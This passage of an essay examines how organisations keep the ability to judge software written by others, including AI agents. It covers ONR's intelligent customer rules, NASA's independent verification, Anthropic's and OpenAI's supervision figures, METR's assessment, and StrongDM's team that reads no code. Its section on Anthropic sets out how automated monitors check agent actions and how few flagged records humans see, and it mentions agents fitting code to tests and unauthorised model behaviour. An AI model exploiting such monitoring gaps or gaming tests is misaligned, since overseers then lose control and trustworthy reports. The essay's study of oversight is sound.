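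The objection is correct, and evaluating a system can't require understanding all of it. But airliners also have a record of decades of flights and accident investigations, and much of each new model has already flown on an older one. Boeing's final version of MCAS had little of that history. Code that an agent wrote last week has none, so its owners can't rely on past success to make up for gaps in their understanding.

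Nobody has measured how much understanding is enough, but the failures in this section suggest that each dangerous function needs somebody who can follow it from the first signal to its effect on the world. This person has to understand how the parts connect but can ignore most of what is inside them. For MCAS, she would have followed a false reading from the sensor through the software and the stabilizer to the pilots. Organisations usually divide work by component, so a function that runs through five components may have an expert on each one but nobody who understands the whole function.

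The people responsible for a part also need to know which assumptions about its neighbours it relies on, including neighbours that haven't changed. The retry relies on the bank ignoring repeats, and MCAS relied on the sensor being right and pilots reacting quickly. Teams can write down such assumptions with little effort. Boeing recorded some of its assumptions but kept them apart from the requirements they supported, and JATR found no obvious way for engineers to notice when an assumption stopped being true.

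People also need to know where their knowledge ends. The FAA's training board lacked information about MCAS and had no way of telling that anything was missing, so it had no reason to ask. A reviewer who knows that she doesn't understand the bank is in a much better position than one who has read the whole repository and thinks she does.

Finally, engineers have to update their understanding as a system changes. Boeing's safety assessment described an earlier version of MCAS than the one that flew, and even a correct judgement of the first version was little help in judging the second. An agent can change a system many times a day, which makes it impractical to repeat the whole evaluation each time. A team can instead keep a short list of dangerous functions and re-examine each one whenever a change affects any part involved in it. For the refund job, this would require one person who can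 trace a refund from approval to the customer's account, and whom colleagues must consult before changing any step in that process.

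## How organisations keep the ability to judge what others built

A company can consult someone who understands a dangerous function from end to end only if it still employs such a person. Companies that buy systems from contractors may be tempted to save that person's salary, since the contractor already employs experts. Britain's nuclear regulator checks that buyers keep experts of their own.

### The intelligent customer

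The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees the companies that hold licences for Britain's nuclear sites. A licensee may hire contractors for work that affects safety, but it remains responsible for the result. In ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors, the regulator therefore expects each licensee to be an "intelligent customer" for such work. This means that the licensee can:

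- recognise where and when it needs the work;
- specify what the contractor has to do;
- understand and set suitable standards;
- supervise and control the work;
- review and evaluate the result, and decide whether to accept it.

ONR illustrates the last ability with a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. If contractors write one, the licensee has to know whether they used a suitable method and the right data and assumptions. It must understand the limits of their analysis, challenge it, and be able to take the lead in presenting the argument to the regulator, but it doesn't need to be able to do the detailed analysis itself. In ONR's view, then, a judge doesn't have to be able to build, provided that the judge knows the plant. The licensee must always have people who understand the plant's actual design and how it operates in every state.

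ONR prefers these people to be the licensee's own employees. It also accepts contractors who have trained and work under the same arrangements as the licensee's staff, because the aim is for the licensee to always be able to call on their knowledge.

When a company builds a new reactor, the firm that designed it at first holds much of the knowledge of the design. ONR expects the company to plan how much of this knowledge it needs and when to bring it in, so that its own capability grows as the designer's role shrinks. Even if the designer stays involved permanently, ONR counts it as outside help. Naur similarly advised that newcomers join a program's team while the people who have its theory are still there.

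Licensees also have to protect this knowledge. They list the posts that affect safety, look for roles that depend on a single person, and plan for that person's absence. If the intelligent customer changes during a project, the old one formally hands over to the new one. Few software companies do as much when a project depends on one developer (a truck factor of one).

To test all this, inspectors pick some of the contracted work and ask the licensee to explain:

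- how it judged that it needed outside expertise, and how the work affects the safety case;
- how it arrived at the specification;
- how it assessed the bids, and why it chose this contractor;
- how it monitored the work, and how it knew that this was enough;
- how it decided that the finished product was good enough.

Answering these questions requires giving reasons, so someone who had only signed the acceptance form would struggle. An inspector could ask the retailer the same questions about the retry in the refund job. The colleague who opened the issue could explain her specification only by saying that refunds kept timing out. She could not explain what the bank does with a second request, and that gap might become obvious before any customer was refunded twice.

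The main cost to the licensee is paying for knowledge its contractors also have. ONR lets licensees limit this cost by supervising work less closely when it matters less to safety.

ONR's guide states a policy but offers little evidence that it works. It lists events to which decisions about contractors contributed, including the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 and the construction of reactors at Flamanville and Olkiluoto. Britain's Astute submarines, which ran late after the Ministry of Defence had cut its technical staff, might also belong on the list. Such cases show that losing control of contractors can be dangerous. Measuring how much an intelligent customer helps would require comparing similar projects with and without one.

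### Independent verification and validation at NASA

NASA also has a third party review its riskiest software. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) quote the agency's definition of independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which an organisation that neither develops nor acquires the software reviews what each phase of development produces. An intelligent customer wouldn't qualify because it acquires the software.

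NASA OIG's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* defines verification as establishing that software complies with its specification, and validation as establishing that it will perform as expected in real operation. The retry in the refund job would pass verification, but it would fail validation if the people checking knew how the bank behaves.

NASA has a facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, where engineers check software they did not develop. The agency's chief engineer's office chooses the projects each year, looking for those where failure is most likely and would do the most harm, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*. The engineers examine how the software behaves in normal conditions and, as NASA's software handbook explains, during faults or other abnormal events. NASA's *Adaptive IV&V for Complex Software Systems* (2022)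 describes how they kept revising their assessment of the risks on the Orion spacecraft and used it to decide what to analyse next.

The checkers work alongside the developers from an early stage. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) argues that this contact is more valuable than the number of faults the checkers report, because constant feedback helps the developers build in safety from the beginning. The contact probably also helps the checkers. Unlike an engineer who receives only the finished code, they can ask why a part was designed the way it was while its designer still remembers.

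*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* lists the benefits usually claimed for IV&V: finding faults earlier, spending less time removing them and producing a more robust product. The evidence for these benefits is mixed. Zelkowitz and Rus analysed IV&V on the space shuttle and judged it successful. But the shuttle programme was unusual because it cost billions of dollars and was planned to last more than 40 years. Zelkowitz and Rus had also done earlier work on the shuttle under a subcontract from NASA's IV&V facility, which had an interest in a good result.

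In another test, however, IV&V improved neither the process nor the product. The Software Engineering Laboratory, as reported in *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, tried the method on two medium-sized projects for calculating spacecraft flight and compared their productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance with those of two similar earlier projects. With only four projects, differences between the teams could have hidden a real benefit. The two tests' results are also compatible if independent checking is worthwhile for software that must not fail over decades but wasteful for ordinary projects.

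NASA argues for IV&V partly from experience. Its handbook says that problems on the shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. This is a good reason to want a second opinion, but it doesn't show how many of those problems independent engineers would have found. Any fault that surfaces late has also got past the checks in place at the time.

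A rule can also fail because people don't apply it. In 2003, NASA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had not made sure that all the relevant projects were assessed for the level of independent verification and validation (IV&V) they needed. NASA had not supplied a complete list of those projects either.

### How Anthropic supervises its models' work

AI companies have to judge work that their own models produce. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it. One employee had not written any code for about five months. In research, people still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

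A Claude model also checks each proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before the change is merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. Companies have rarely compared a supervision practice with real failures in this way.

The result is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and about two thirds of the bugs would still have reached users. The company also presents the bugs as mistakes its engineers had made, so the test doesn't show how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote, where the author and the reviewer may share blind spots.

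Anthropic reports other signs that its models need less correction. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic uses another Claude model to classify a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no correction, so a session with a defect that nobody noticed could easily count as a success.

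Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code grows. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one remark, but it fits what Storey calls cognitive debt, and it comes from someone at a company with every reason to use its own tools well.

In September 2026, Anthropic published further figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic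 also said Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

That statement means a person was involved in every kind of work on the list, but we can't tell from it how well the person understood the work, since "supervises" could cover anything from a close reading to a glance at the result. The company based the estimate on internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

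The figures on monitoring are more specific. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, this comes to at least 21,000 blocked. A second system examined records of the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for more automated review. People looked at about 50 of these:

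50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.05%, or one flagged record in 2,000

The second system flags only one or two records in every thousand, so people see roughly one record in every one to two million this way. They may see far more during ordinary code review, but Anthropic's monitoring figures don't cover that.

The monitors check for immediate threats and for harmful behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. An agent that adds a retry to a refund job is doing what someone asked, within its permissions, so a monitor shouldn't stop it. This monitoring can keep agents under control, but it doesn't help the company's engineers understand the code.

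### OpenAI's figures and an outside assessment

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built what it called an automated research intern. The system carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

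This figure is more informative about supervision than a statement that people remain in charge, because it shows how often they had to act. It is still hard to interpret, since an engineer who grants access to a file and one who corrects a false assumption have both intervened, but only the second needed to understand the work. The figure also leaves out problems that nobody noticed. OpenAI has promised more information about the problems it does find. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company will regularly publish accounts of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and that it began with six.

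Both companies are reporting on themselves. Anthropic has also let outsiders look, in an arrangement that partly resembles IV&V. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

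In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models as of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People who had not built the models could therefore form their own view of them once they had enough access.

Readers can't easily check that view. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help others speed up their development. METR was allowed to say that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it.

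METR was judging the speed and risk of Anthropic's research. That kind of assessment can't replace the work of NASA's checkers, who look for faults in particular software. Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. If they stay long enough, they may learn things that an interview wouldn't reveal.

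### Sign-off, owners and code written by hand

Most software companies have no regulator to test their engineers' understanding and rely on rules about who may write or accept a change. The table compares four such rules. The second and third columns are partly inference, because teams rarely explain what knowledge their rules are supposed to protect.

| Rule | Knowledge that stays in use | Main cost |
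|---|---|---|
| A senior engineer approves the change | What has gone wrong before, in this system or similar ones | Senior engineers' time |
| Each component has a named owner | Why the component is as it is | Delays, and a serious loss if the owner leaves |
| People write some of the code by hand | Programming skill, and close knowledge of those parts | Slower delivery |
| Nobody reads the code, and people describe what it must do | What users need | Heavy use of AI models, and little knowledge of how the code works |

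The best-known example of the first rule comes from Amazon. In March 2026, after outages of the company's online shop, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. It cited an internal briefing that listed such changes as a factor in a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved code written by AI.

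The two accounts differ on the cause of the outages. If Amazon is right, requiring senior approval for AI-assisted changes would have prevented few of them. Neither account gives failure rates with and without senior approval, so the case shows how a worried company might respond but not whether the response works.

Research on reviewers gives the rule limited support, since even the advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed many silent defects. The Microsoft findings on familiar files suggest that an engineer who knows the component may be a better reviewer than a senior engineer who doesn't. A senior engineer from another team could approve the refund job's retry without questioning it.

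Approval also takes up a lot of time. Suppose that five engineers each submit two changes a day, and that a careful review takes 20 minutes:

5 × 2 × 20 = 200 minutes

The senior engineer would spend more than three hours a day on reviews. If agents doubled the number of changes, she would spend nearly seven and have little time left for the building and repairing that made her judgement good. She would probably start approving changes more quickly.

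There is better evidence for naming an owner for each component, because strongly owned Windows components had fewer failures. But a strong owner in that study was someone who had done much of the work on the component. A company can easily assign a name to every component, but the name means little if agents make all the changes and the owner just approves them. Companies could reasonably ask owners from time to time to explain how their component fails, much as ONR's inspectors ask licensees to explain their decisions.

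Some developers keep the difficult parts of the work for themselves, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to keep some manual control. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives this habit some support, but an hour-long session can't show how much code a company's engineers should write to stay competent over several years.

If a team can write only a little code by hand, it should probably choose code where a hidden mistake would do serious damage, such as the part of the refund job that handles a missing reply.

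### A team that reads no code

StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, has taken the opposite approach. In February 2026, its three-person AI team announced that people must not write or review its code. The team writes specifications and "scenarios", which describe what a user should be able to accomplish, and AI agents keep working on the code until it does well enough.

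The team keeps the scenarios outside the repository so that agents can't write code that merely fits them. Many scenarios have no single correct output, so a model estimates what share of the observed runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of the other companies' services its software connects to, including Slack and Jira, so that it can run large numbers of scenarios safely.

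These precautions address some of the usual objections to relying on tests. An agent can't copy an expected answer it has never seen, and scenarios written from the user's point of view are less likely to depend on a particular function name. But the services are imitations, so a faulty product could pass every scenario for the same reason that the retry passed its test. The danger is considerable for software that controls who can enter a company's systems, because someone who gains access by mistake may not report it.

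The team suggested that a company following its method should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer. Over 220 working days, that comes to $220,000 a year, which is more than many engineers earn.

StrongDM's announcement shows that a small team of specialists can work this way and believes in the results. It does not compare the team's fault counts or repair times with those of a team that reads its code. The method may suit new products better than old ones, because the people who write a new product's scenarios also decided what it should do. With a twenty-year-old system, they would first have to find out what its users have come to depend on.

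StrongDM's team could probably answer many of the questions that ONR's inspectors ask, such as where its specifications came from, how it monitored the agents and why it accepted the result. But ONR also requires a licensee to have people who understand the actual design, and the team has deliberately given up much of that understanding. If its agents can't repair a serious fault, somebody will have to read the code for the first time while the system is failing.
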